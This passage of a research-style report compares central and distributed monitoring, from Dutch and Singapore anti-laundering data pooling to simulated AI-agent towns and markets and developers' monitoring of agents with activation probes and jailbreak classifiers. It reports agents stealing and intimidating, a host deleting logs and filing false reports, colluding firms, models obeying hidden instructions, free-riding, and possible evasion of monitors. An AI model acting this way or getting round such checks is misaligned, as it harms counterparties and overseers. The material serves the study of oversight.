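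TMNL closed for legal reasons before anyone could settle those questions. A Dutch bill would have let banks pool the transactions of all their clients, apart from private individuals' payments under €100. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member of parliament cited the Dutch privacy authority's warning of unprecedented mass surveillance and the Council of State's advice to abandon joint monitoring. The European Union then agreed on a regulation with narrower limits. The banks decided to close TMNL because its model was incompatible with that regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments ‘premature’ wind down of TMNL*).

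An official comparison of the two laws, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, shows that the EU regulation is wider in some ways. It lets institutions from different sectors and countries share data, including information about a client's owners and suspicious transactions as well as ordinary payments. But they may only share data on clients who have a higher risk of laundering or whose risk they need more information to assess. An institution must also make its own judgement before acting, rather than rely on the shared information alone.

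The second restriction fits Hertha's finding that banks should not blindly trust a central score. The first restriction excludes some of the cases where pooling should help most. A skilled mule's account looks ordinary to their own bank, so the bank has no reason to class them as high-risk, and the payments that would complete the pattern stay out of the pool. The $4 refund claims of the bicycle repair shop's agent would stay out of a similarly restricted pool for the same reason.

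The regulation applies from July 2027. In the meantime, the Dutch financial intelligence unit has helped to start a European pilot in which banks and authorities share information on specific cases under existing law, according to the Dutch Ministries of Finance and of Justice and Security's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025). The pilot is much closer to separate investigators sharing their findings than to a central monitor reading every payment.

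Singapore chose a limited system from the start. In April 2024 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a platform called COSMIC with six large banks. Wong (2024), then finance minister, told parliament that it was aimed at criminals who exploit the separation between banks by holding accounts at several. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* explains that a bank can share information about a customer only when warning signs pass set thresholds, and only for three kinds of crime, including the misuse of trade finance. Sharing was voluntary in the first phase.

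COSMIC has the same weakness as the hybrid in which sellers forward only their suspicious refund claims, because evidence too slight for one bank to act on never reaches the others.

MAS considers the early results encouraging enough to add more banks and more kinds of crime over the next two years. According to Open Gov Asia's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026), MAS credits the platform with helping banks identify suspicious networks, file additional reports and close many questionable accounts. These results show activity more than accuracy, since banks sometimes close accounts just to avoid risk. An honest customer rejected by six banks because of one shared warning is also worse off than one rejected by a single bank. Singapore has included safeguards against this.

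MAS is now considering something closer to full pooling for scams. Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* that MAS will begin a study in early 2027 to design a shared detection system. Unlike laundering, scams often prompt complaints from victims, which would give such a system a steady supply of labels.

### The limits of synthetic data

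Neither TMNL nor COSMIC shows what share of launderers pooling catches, so all estimates of recall come from artificial data. Such data is good for comparing arrangements because BIS could run siloed and pooled monitoring on the same payments and check both against a complete list of wrongdoers, which is impossible with real payments. The ranking of the arrangements is therefore more believable than the percentages.

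The order still depends on which schemes the researchers planted, because a model that detects networks will do well on data full of networks. Aurora contained only networked schemes that lasted at most 14 days, so it did not test detection of laundering spread over a year. Hertha's ten types are a better sample, but all of them, including the three that were "new" to the model, came from experts and published reports, which describe schemes that someone has already discovered.

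Aurora also assumed that every institution recorded the same fields in the same format with nothing missing. This favours pooling, because institutions pooling real data would have to match inconsistent records from dozens of computer systems. Aurora further assumed that laundering patterns stayed the same over time, but real launderers would change their methods once they learned what the pooled data could reveal. This second assumption favours any trained model, central or local, and we would need a simulation in which the criminals could adapt to tell which kind would lose more accuracy.

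BIS recommends long pilots that use real data and run alongside current monitoring. These could show how many useful leads pooling adds and how much work its false alarms create. They could not measure recall exactly, because nobody would know about the launderers that both systems missed.

### From bank accounts to AI agents

Some of the results should carry over to AI agents fairly directly. When the repair shop's agent collects $4 refunds from 300 sellers, the payments form the same pattern as the Hertha schemes in which many accounts pay one, and a monitor that sees all of them has a similar advantage. The false dispute over $900 worth of wheels is more like a cash scheme, since one observer has the important facts. The Hertha results also suggest that a seller should treat a central monitor's warning as one more piece of evidence to weigh against what it knows about the order.

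Banks must by law check who their customers are, so an account number leads to a person or company, and two payments to the same account are easy to connect. AI agents have no equivalent system yet. An agent can use a different email address for every seller, so without identity binding a central monitor would have the payments but could not connect them. Singapore's MAS is starting to address this problem for financial transactions by developing a common protocol for banks to verify an agent and establish what its owner has authorised it to do, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026).

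Laundering also leaves a trail, because the money has to keep moving until it reaches the organiser, but many harms by agents leave none. When the repair shop's agent buys uncertified brake pads, it makes one ordinary payment to an ordinary seller, which would not look suspicious even if a monitor pooled every payment in the country. The experiments also used tidy tables of payments, so they provide little evidence about how well a central monitor could find patterns in millions of emails and tool calls.

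Labels are likely to be the hardest part to reproduce. The law requires banks to investigate suspicious payments, so they employ investigators, who still confirm only a small share of laundering. Sellers of bicycle parts have no such duty. A seller who opens the returned box, finds an intact chain and refuses the refund has confirmed a case of fraud, but a central model can learn from it only if the seller reports the finding.

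## Experiments with populations of AI agents

A seller of bicycle parts may soon use an AI agent to answer refund emails. Distributed monitoring would then depend on such agents noticing bad conduct, reporting it and ignoring false ratings. Researchers have tested these abilities in simulated towns and markets, where they can change the rules while keeping the agents the same.

No published experiment appears to have tested a central monitor and independent local observers on the same agents and counted each one's correct detections and false alarms. The closest experiment compares two ways of keeping the records.

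### A central host and a shared record

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents that could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. All ten ran on the same Grok model, chosen because an earlier simulated town of Grok agents had been exceptionally violent. The profile of one agent, Anchor, included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

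In the last of their four studies, the agents belonged to three organisations. Under the central arrangement, one organisation ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every complaint. Under the shared record, an action went ahead only if the computers of both other organisations accepted it. The researchers ran each arrangement five times with honest organisations and five times with one that cheated. The cheating organisation let its own agents' crimes through, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against innocent agents. Each run lasted two simulated days.

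| Arrangement | Crimes committed | Crimes blocked | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed by the host |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed as a cheat |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

These results mostly follow from the design, because a host that deletes its log will never find its own agents guilty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who developed the shared-record software, therefore treat the results as checks that the experiment worked. They did not test whether an organisation could refuse its rivals' legitimate actions, which is an obvious abuse of the shared record.

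Both arrangements also enforced the same simple rule against four commands that software can recognise by name. The study therefore compares the effects of who controls the record, and provides little evidence about who is better at noticing wrongdoing. Neither arrangement would block a false refund claim, for example, because it is an ordinary email.

The researchers expected victims to stop complaining once the cheating host had ignored them, but agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. None of the complaints succeeded, yet no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation, which the rules allowed.

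This is a bad sign for designs in which the threat of leaving keeps a central monitor honest. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, worked out when that threat should be effective. In their model, the members of a group share a fixed cost κ equally, and their leader can gain d per round by exploiting one of them. The victim notices and leaves with probability α. If members can leave after every round, the threat deters a leader with discount factor δ only while the group's size m satisfies:

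m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ/(d(1 − δ))

Suppose some sellers share a monitor that costs $100 a week, and the leader who runs it can make $10 a week by misusing one seller's records. If the victim has a 50% chance of noticing and leaving, and δ is 0.95, the threat of leaving deters misuse in groups of up to 10. If the victim always notices and leaves, the limit rises only to 14. In a group of 300, one departure would add about a tenth of a cent to the leader's weekly costs. The model assumes that nobody else leaves in protest. If others did, the threat would be stronger.

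Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations with 30 agents each, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Several groups usually formed, and exploited members did leave. New groups then grew, and the cycle repeated. In the same situations, the larger GPT-6 Sol began exploiting members more often than Luna did. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a more trustworthy central monitor.

### Noticing bad counterparties

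*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. To test the customer agents' judgement, the researchers gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions to visiting agents, then counted the payments these businesses received.

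Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, though strongly worded hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may well do better. But resisting persuasion is weaker evidence of good judgement than catching a fraud would be, because an agent can ignore a boastful description without knowing whether an award it mentions is real.

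With every model, customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, even when other businesses were about to make offers. A dishonest seller with a bad reputation may therefore keep its customers by answering quickly. Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

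The market had no ratings or repeat business. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) added ratings to a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. The sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers tried three leading models as buyers.

The ratings clearly separated honest sellers, who kept nearly perfect scores, from the deceiver, whose identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The deceiver took less than 5% of the revenue when it had three of the twelve seller identities, and 10% to 17% when it had nine. Both figures are far below its share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the bad deals. They did this partly by buying less: bids fell from about ten per round to six as the deceiver's identities increased from three to nine. The buyers also used the ratings inconsistently.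 When the deceiver had six identities, adding a software harness around the Gemini buyers cut its share of revenue by about 30%, which suggests that the buyers had been overlooking useful evidence.

### Reporting and gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison between siloed monitoring and shared judgements. In its main game, agents meet in random pairs, and no pair meets twice. One agent in each pair can give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. In the siloed version, only those two know what happened, while in the shared version the recipient also posts a comment for everyone to read.

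Zhu and colleagues proved that selfish agents should never help in the siloed version. With comments, helping can be in their interest if the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit. The eight models they tested behaved much as predicted. Without comments, six never helped, and GPT-4o mini helped most often, 36% of the time. With comments, the models helped 60% to 100% of the time. Reasoning models usually criticised agents that refused to help, while ordinary chat models mostly posted neutral remarks.

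Gossip between agents made much less difference in Ren, Fu and colleagues' *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025). Twenty GPT-4o mini agents played a prisoner's dilemma and could choose whom to deal with again. They cooperated 93% of the time with both gossip and records of each partner's reputation, 90% with only the records, 46% with only gossip, and 9% with neither.

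The results probably differ because agents in this game could meet the same partners repeatedly and learn from their own experience. A seller that gets one $4 refund claim a year from a repair shop is more like the agents that never meet twice, so it has more to gain from other sellers' reports. However, those reports may be too favorable. In another of Ren and colleagues' scenarios, about 90% of the gossip was positive.

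In both studies, agents always knew how their own partner had behaved, whereas a seller facing a claim about a scratched part often doesn't. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents spread and use information than about how they judge ambiguous cases.

Agents in the simulated town reported more crimes when reporting was convenient. When they had to walk to a police station, they reported 16% of crimes in one version of the town and 4% in another. When they could report from anywhere, the rate rose to about a third in both. They rarely accused anyone falsely. In one version, only 3 of 39 reports matched no crime. But the offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. An anonymous complaint system might reduce retaliation, though it would also make false complaints easier.

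Hyland-Wood and colleagues also report that their signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. The witness figure doesn't measure how reliable AI agents are, because the simulation decided those cases at random, using the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action. The comparison shows how valuable complete records would be if agents' testimony were as inconclusive as evidence in ordinary police work.

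### False ratings

Zhu and colleagues tested how well agents resisted lies by adding two that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars. The honest agents compared the public comments with their own experience, then gave less weight to the false ones and stopped helping the liars.

A large Sybil attack would be a harder test than two liars. Agents would also find it harder to check a rating for a stranger than for someone they had dealt with. As a defence, each buyer could rely on ratings from a network it already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of 66 million payments by agents, with simulated attackers. It calculated ratings from chains of payments that connected a seller to businesses the buyer already trusted. These ratings were about 23 times as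 hard to manipulate as a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

An attack would still have cost only 20% of what the 813 buyers in the test had spent. The recorded payments totaled $6.1 million and averaged about nine cents, so this protection may be too weak for a market that suddenly starts handling large orders.

The form of a rating also affects cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant. Even with an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than with full comments. A reputation system for agents should therefore probably store the reason for each complaint as well as a score, since language models need little compute to read the reasons.

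### Responding to misconduct

Penalties had little effect on the town's worst offender, Anchor. In the study that allowed reports from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and committed 86% of the crimes. Penalised agents typically offended again within one simulated hour, partly because intimidation gained them more influence than it lost on average. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven report removed 210, but agents reported only a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 70 points. Even if every report were proven, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for intimidation to lose influence on average.

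Anchor's instructions probably mattered more, because they called for conflict and no penalty changed them. This supports directing penalties at the principal, who can rewrite the instructions. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when the rules included a promise that every crime would be proved (11 compared with 28), but the promise itself may have caused the difference.

Blocking forbidden commands worked better, preventing every crime in eight runs, whatever Anchor attempted. When the software instead allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching. A block therefore also has to cover obvious substitutes for the forbidden action.

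Agents also seem to be poor at running their own punishment systems. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others after seeing how much each had contributed to a common fund. This option sustains contributions among people, but it slightly reduced them among agents, regardless of model size. The agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reliably identified the offenders that their instructions told them to punish. But when the model also set the penalties, they were too low, and uncooperative agents took over by the second round. Higher fixed penalties reversed this outcome. It might therefore be sensible to let agents identify offenders but set the penalties by a common rule.

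In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group that could punish its members and one that could not. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, reasoning models often chose the group without punishment and free-rode on others' contributions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

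### Collusion that nobody reports

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two firms that sold the same two products would collude. Each firm's agent chose how much of each product to make. The firms could compete in both markets, or they could take one market each and keep prices high. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices and quantities.

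The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and one with a central enforcer. The enforcer was a simple program that looked for suspicious patterns in the public sales figures. It first warned firms, then fined them 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and suspended them as a last resort. The researchers ran each version 90 times with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and graded collusion by how far the firms divided the markets compared with independent competitors.

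| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban | 44% | 69% |
| Central enforcer | 6% | 24% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under the ban than without it. The enforcer reduced collusion for every combination of models. This result is the best experimental evidence that a central monitor can reduce a harm that neither party would report.

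The size of the effect is less certain, because the enforcer penalised firms for the same signs of divided markets that served as the measure of collusion. The agents also received notices about what the enforcer was monitoring, so they could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits did fall by 16%, but partly because of the fines. The experiment included no firms known to be honest, so it cannot show how often the enforcer would punish innocent ones. It also gave customers no way to complain, so it does not compare central with local detection.

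The enforcer needed no incentive to do its job. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) instead considers a supervisor that is itself a self-interested AI agent and would rather not inspect work closely. The designer therefore has to reward the supervisor for inspecting carefully as well as the workers for working. This is an economic model with no language-model agents in it. Ray finds that when conditions change, the designer should adjust the number of workers and leave their incentives alone, and that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. In the model, one designer sets the terms for every agent, so the results apply more readily to a company's own agents than to a market of agents with different owners.

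### How far the results carry over

Wrongdoing is probably far more common in these experiments than among real agents. One of the town's ten agents committed most of the crimes, and the deceiver in the used-car market controlled at least a quarter of the sellers whenever it was present. None of these experiments tests how agents cope when wrongdoing is rare and most accusations are false.

The runs were also short. Each agent in Zhu and colleagues' main game decided only four times whether to help, which leaves little time for a patient cheat to build up a good record before stealing. Results varied widely between runs with the same setup. In the town with a shared record and a cheating organisation, the software blocked 93 crimes in one run and between 4 and 14 in each of the others.

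Many of the experiments gave every agent the same model, so the agents may have shared blind spots. The models also become outdated quickly. Ren and colleagues based their main results on GPT-4o mini, which is several generations old, and its successors may be better at both detecting and committing fraud.

In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation is seeking proposals for simulations in which leading models interact for long periods with realistic tools, memories and budgets. Much larger populations may be affordable. The most expensive runs of the ten-agent town cost no more than $14 for two simulated days. If costs rose in proportion to the number of agents, researchers could run a town of 10,000 agents, with just one made dishonest, for up to $14,000.

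## Central monitors in service

Real agents probably misbehave far less often than the ones in these simulated towns and markets, and a monitor has to find the misconduct in much more traffic. The companies that develop the models run the largest central monitors, which cover the agents used by their own staff and those run by their customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company confines models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, closely monitors them when its staff start using them, and protects against misuse and misalignment once customers have them. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developer or user did not intend.

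### From log to alert

Monitoring starts with a log of what the agent received, reasoned and did. A developer gets most of this automatically because the model runs on its servers, but a bank that deploys agents has to collect it. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing the records would become impractically expensive if their example bank kept every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents.

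Reading logs closely costs even more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, although the team also had some 1.2 million file fragments to examine. A developer could not afford this for every session, so it needs a cheap way to choose which sessions to read closely.

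OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company makes that choice. At every token, small detectors check the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators check the agent's tool calls, available reasoning and full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published two months later, lists four automated layers that come before human responders: activation probes, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation.

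The later layers read whole sessions because individual actions can mislead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. The repair shop's agent might ask a seller about returns, photograph a chain and request a refund. Each step would look reasonable, and only the agent's reasoning between them would show that it knew the chain was intact.

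Developers also look for patterns across many users. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to analyze users' responses and find out when a model has done something wrong and why. If the shop's owner writes, "I never told you to drop that supplier", the complaint may reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for. This central monitor therefore depends on a local signal, because it relies on the owner to notice the problem.

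When OpenAI's system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is sensible, but the process can take an hour, and the purchasing agent could empty the shop's account in seconds.

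Stopping that kind of harm requires a check that can act during the session. Claude Code's automatic classifier does this for individual tool calls, and OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running models that can pause a session and alert the user. The central monitor detects a possible problem, and the user, who knows the task, can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of internal cases of model misbehaviour. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI itself rated everything they missed as low severity. But the test covered only known failures.

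A developer can also suspend a customer's account. This stops every agent instance the account runs on that company's models, including those doing legitimate work. For a small shop that relies on its agent to order parts, a mistaken suspension could cost more than the suspected fraud.

### What the checks cost

Anthropic's publications on its classifiers show how checking in tiers reduces the computing required. These classifiers protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. In the original system, one classifier checked each prompt and another checked each reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the extra computing by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai traffic and counting the tokens each classifier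 would have to process.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the newer system, describes a linear probe that checks exchanges first. The probe's score is a weighted sum of Claude's activations, with learned weights. This takes very little extra compute because Claude has already computed the activations. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a small separate classifier, and the system averages the two results on the logit scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, if the probe gives a 90% probability of harm and the classifier gives 30%, their logits are 2.20 and −0.85. The average is 0.67, or a probability of about 66%.

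Anthropic found that combining probes with separate classifiers made the system more robust as well as cheaper. One probable reason for the added robustness is that the probe uses Claude's internal activity and the classifier uses the text, so they should make fewer of the same mistakes than two models reading the same text.

*Exstill* (2026) brings together the main results from Anthropic's papers:

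| | Original classifiers | Probe first, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on harmless traffic | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of harmless queries refused |

The original classifiers also cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The comparison is less exact than it looks. Anthropic estimated the 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, one of its largest models at the time, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model. The refusal rates also come from different traffic. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain most of a twentyfold drop, because tiering alone can produce one. If the cheap check costs c on every exchange, the expensive check costs C, and the cheap check passes on a share f, the average cost is:

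c + fC

If the cheap check added 0.1% and passed on 4% of exchanges to a check that cost 23.7%, the total would be about 1%.

The saving is limited because the expensive check never receives the harmful exchanges that the cheap probe clears. To miss fewer of them, the developer has to set the probe to send plenty of harmless traffic to the expensive check too, which raises f and the cost.

Google has found similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most of the picture and left the ambiguous parts to slower layers. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two together outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These figures are hard to reconcile, since checking 8% of the traffic should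 cost about a twelfth as much as checking all of it, unless the exchanges passed on are unusually short. Google's researchers had most trouble making a probe that worked on short inputs also work on long ones, which matters for agents because their sessions can last for days.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents for misalignment takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's investigators have to follow long sessions full of tool calls, whereas Anthropic's classifiers judge one exchange at a time. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it.

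*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this overhead. If the repair shop's agent used $40 of computing a month, a 20% overhead would cost the developer $8 a month. The sellers would get much of the benefit if monitoring exposed a false refund claim, but they pay the developer nothing. A developer that cares only about its own costs will therefore spend too little to protect its customers' counterparties. It has stronger reasons to look for misconduct that could harm itself, and false refund claims do not appear among the behaviours OpenAI's investigators look for.

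### The people who read the alerts

OpenAI's first published figures show a light load for reviewers, although the base-rate arithmetic suggests that false alarms could easily overwhelm them. In March 2026 the company described a system that monitored its employees' coding agents. Blockchain News' *OpenAI GPT-5.4 monitors AI agents misalignment* reports that the system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of completion. Over five months it processed tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts for people to review, and none at the highest level.

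That is about seven alerts a day. If each took an hour to review, the work would require slightly more than one full-time reviewer. If 1% of 20 million sessions raised an alert, reviewing them at the same pace would require about 230 reviewers.

Few alerts can mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI's system caught everything that employees had independently reported, along with other behaviour. But a commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a discussion of OpenAI's announcement, objected that employee reports are a weak test. Employees mostly report what they notice, which is probably the more obvious misconduct. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much the system missed in real traffic. Banks have the same problem measuring how much money laundering they miss.

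OpenAI now also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows what they should find. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) report gaps in the system's coverage as of that July.

Google DeepMind has tested a prototype monitor on about one million tasks by internal coding agents. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, the misconduct it found was mostly overzealousness, with no sign of malice. An overzealous agent is often harder to judge than a malicious one because it is trying to do its job. If the repair shop's agent asks a supplier for a discount six times in one afternoon, a reviewer needs to know something about the trade to decide whether that is persistence or harassment.

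Most companies don't have OpenAI's engineers or alarms that go off so rarely. Srikumar and Nguyen compare these companies to computer security teams, whose analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false. They write that 71% of people who work in security operations centres suffer from burnout, and that analysts routinely miss important signals.

### Monitoring according to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match the amount of monitoring to the risk of each agent's work. They believe that engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. An agent that checks loan applications should have detailed logs and frequent checks, while one that summarises meetings needs much less. Companies can start doing this without waiting for an industry standard.

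Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap applies a similar approach to the company's own agents. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe it as a framework for managing the advanced AI that Google uses internally. Access limits, detection, responses and human review all become stricter as the measured risk rises, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). The roadmap has four levels of detection, with methods that include monitoring an agent's written reasoning, actions and activations. Its three levels of response include alerts after the event, access restrictions and the ability to shut an agent down.

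The roadmap aims to prevent loss of control, sabotage of research and direct harm such as the destruction of critical assets. In *Google DeepMind unveils a plan to protect itself*, the company's security vice-president, Four Flynn, said that a significant amount of it was already in place. Google can measure an agent's risk fairly well because it owns the systems the agent works on and decides what the agent may access. A model developer knows much less about how its customers use their agents.

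Tiering also depends on how one defines risk. Judged by the size of its orders, the purchasing agent of a six-person bicycle shop is low-risk and would get little attention. Partnership on AI would probably place it higher, because its criteria include what is at stake, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and what the agent can do. The purchasing agent makes payments, sends messages, chooses its own tools and may remember past sessions. But even this broader test might not flag the uncertified brake pads, because the risk comes from the part rather than from how the agent buys it.

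Sampling has a similar weakness. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams cut costs by logging, for example, one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, a monitor would have only a 26% chance of recording at least one of the shop's 300 refund emails. Sampling is good for estimating how common a behaviour is across millions of agents, but a developer that wants to catch a particular agent has to run at least a lightweight check on all its traffic.

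Some people would rather restrict agents than monitor them. A spending limit would stop the purchasing agent from emptying the account, without anyone having to read its logs. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but reply that they only work against failures someone has predicted. A $4 refund is well below any sensible spending limit, and banning refund requests would also block the legitimate ones.

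### What only the developer can see

A developer, unlike a seller, can compare an agent's email about a broken chain with the reasoning that led to it. Developers may not always have this advantage, and SecurityBrief New Zealand asks whether future models' reasoning will remain as easy to inspect.

Activations are even less accessible to outsiders. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers of closed-weight models, who keep the parameters private, have access that outsiders lack. OpenAI can run activation detectors on its own models, but a seller, an insurer or a regulator cannot unless OpenAI gives them access.

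The developer also sees many accounts at once. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to send money to a stranger. Each owner sees one odd payment, while the developer may find the same instructions in the sessions of 500 customers. It could then warn or protect the next customer before their agent opens the page. No seller or owner could recognise the attack so early, and this is probably the strongest argument for monitoring by developers.

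The logs also contain some of the counterparties' evidence. When a seller replies, "we opened the box and this chain is intact", the agent's model has to read the reply to answer it, so the developer receives the objection along with the original claim, even if the seller never complained to the developer. OpenAI looks for unknown failures by examining how users respond, and a developer could extend this method to counterparties. It would have to treat their replies with caution, since a dishonest seller could also write that a broken chain was intact.

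### What the developer cannot see

A developer can see only what happens in its software. It may not even know whether an action an agent requested took place, as Anthropic found with financial trades. A monitor run by the developer is therefore much better at finding bad intentions than bad outcomes.

It also sees only its own models. A repair shop might use one company's model to plan purchases and another's to write emails because the second is cheaper. Suppose the shop's agent makes fourteen suspicious refund claims in fourteen orders, and each developer sees seven. With the likelihood ratio of 2 from the earlier example, someone who saw all fourteen would put the probability of dishonesty at 62%, while each developer would put it at only 1.3%.

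Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it does. Whoever runs the model can log everything, including its activations, but doesn't have to share any of it with the developer. If the repair shop's owner ran such a model, they might be the only person with a record of its reasoning.

Outside observers see agents' actions without knowing whose agent is responsible. Transluce, a research organisation, publishes cases of agents acting on the public internet, and its *Research* lists several in which the model and operator are unknown. Another report covers agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, which come from three developers, so no single developer could have seen all of this activity in its own logs.

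Companies could combine their partial views more easily if they recorded the same things. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. The format would also have to specify who may read the records and how long anyone may keep them. Even with a common format, each company would still have to agree to share its logs.

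### Open environments

A developer with perfect logs would still be in a weaker position than a company monitoring its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Google's internal coding agents fit this description. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents work through public infrastructure with no central governing authority.

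The repair shop's agent is in an open environment when it emails sellers it found through a web search. No marketplace records the offer, the delivery and the complaint together. The shop's developer, the card network and the seller each hold part of the record, and nobody is responsible for assembling it. A central monitor therefore exists there only if someone creates one and persuades the others to send it their records.

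An owner can limit the problem by allowing the agent to buy only through marketplaces with common rules. This gives the marketplace a better view but may exclude the cheapest supplier, or the only one that still stocks an old part. Reid and colleagues find that as agents move from internal systems to shared and open ones, the organisation that deploys them becomes less able to apply the available controls itself. These controls depend increasingly on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

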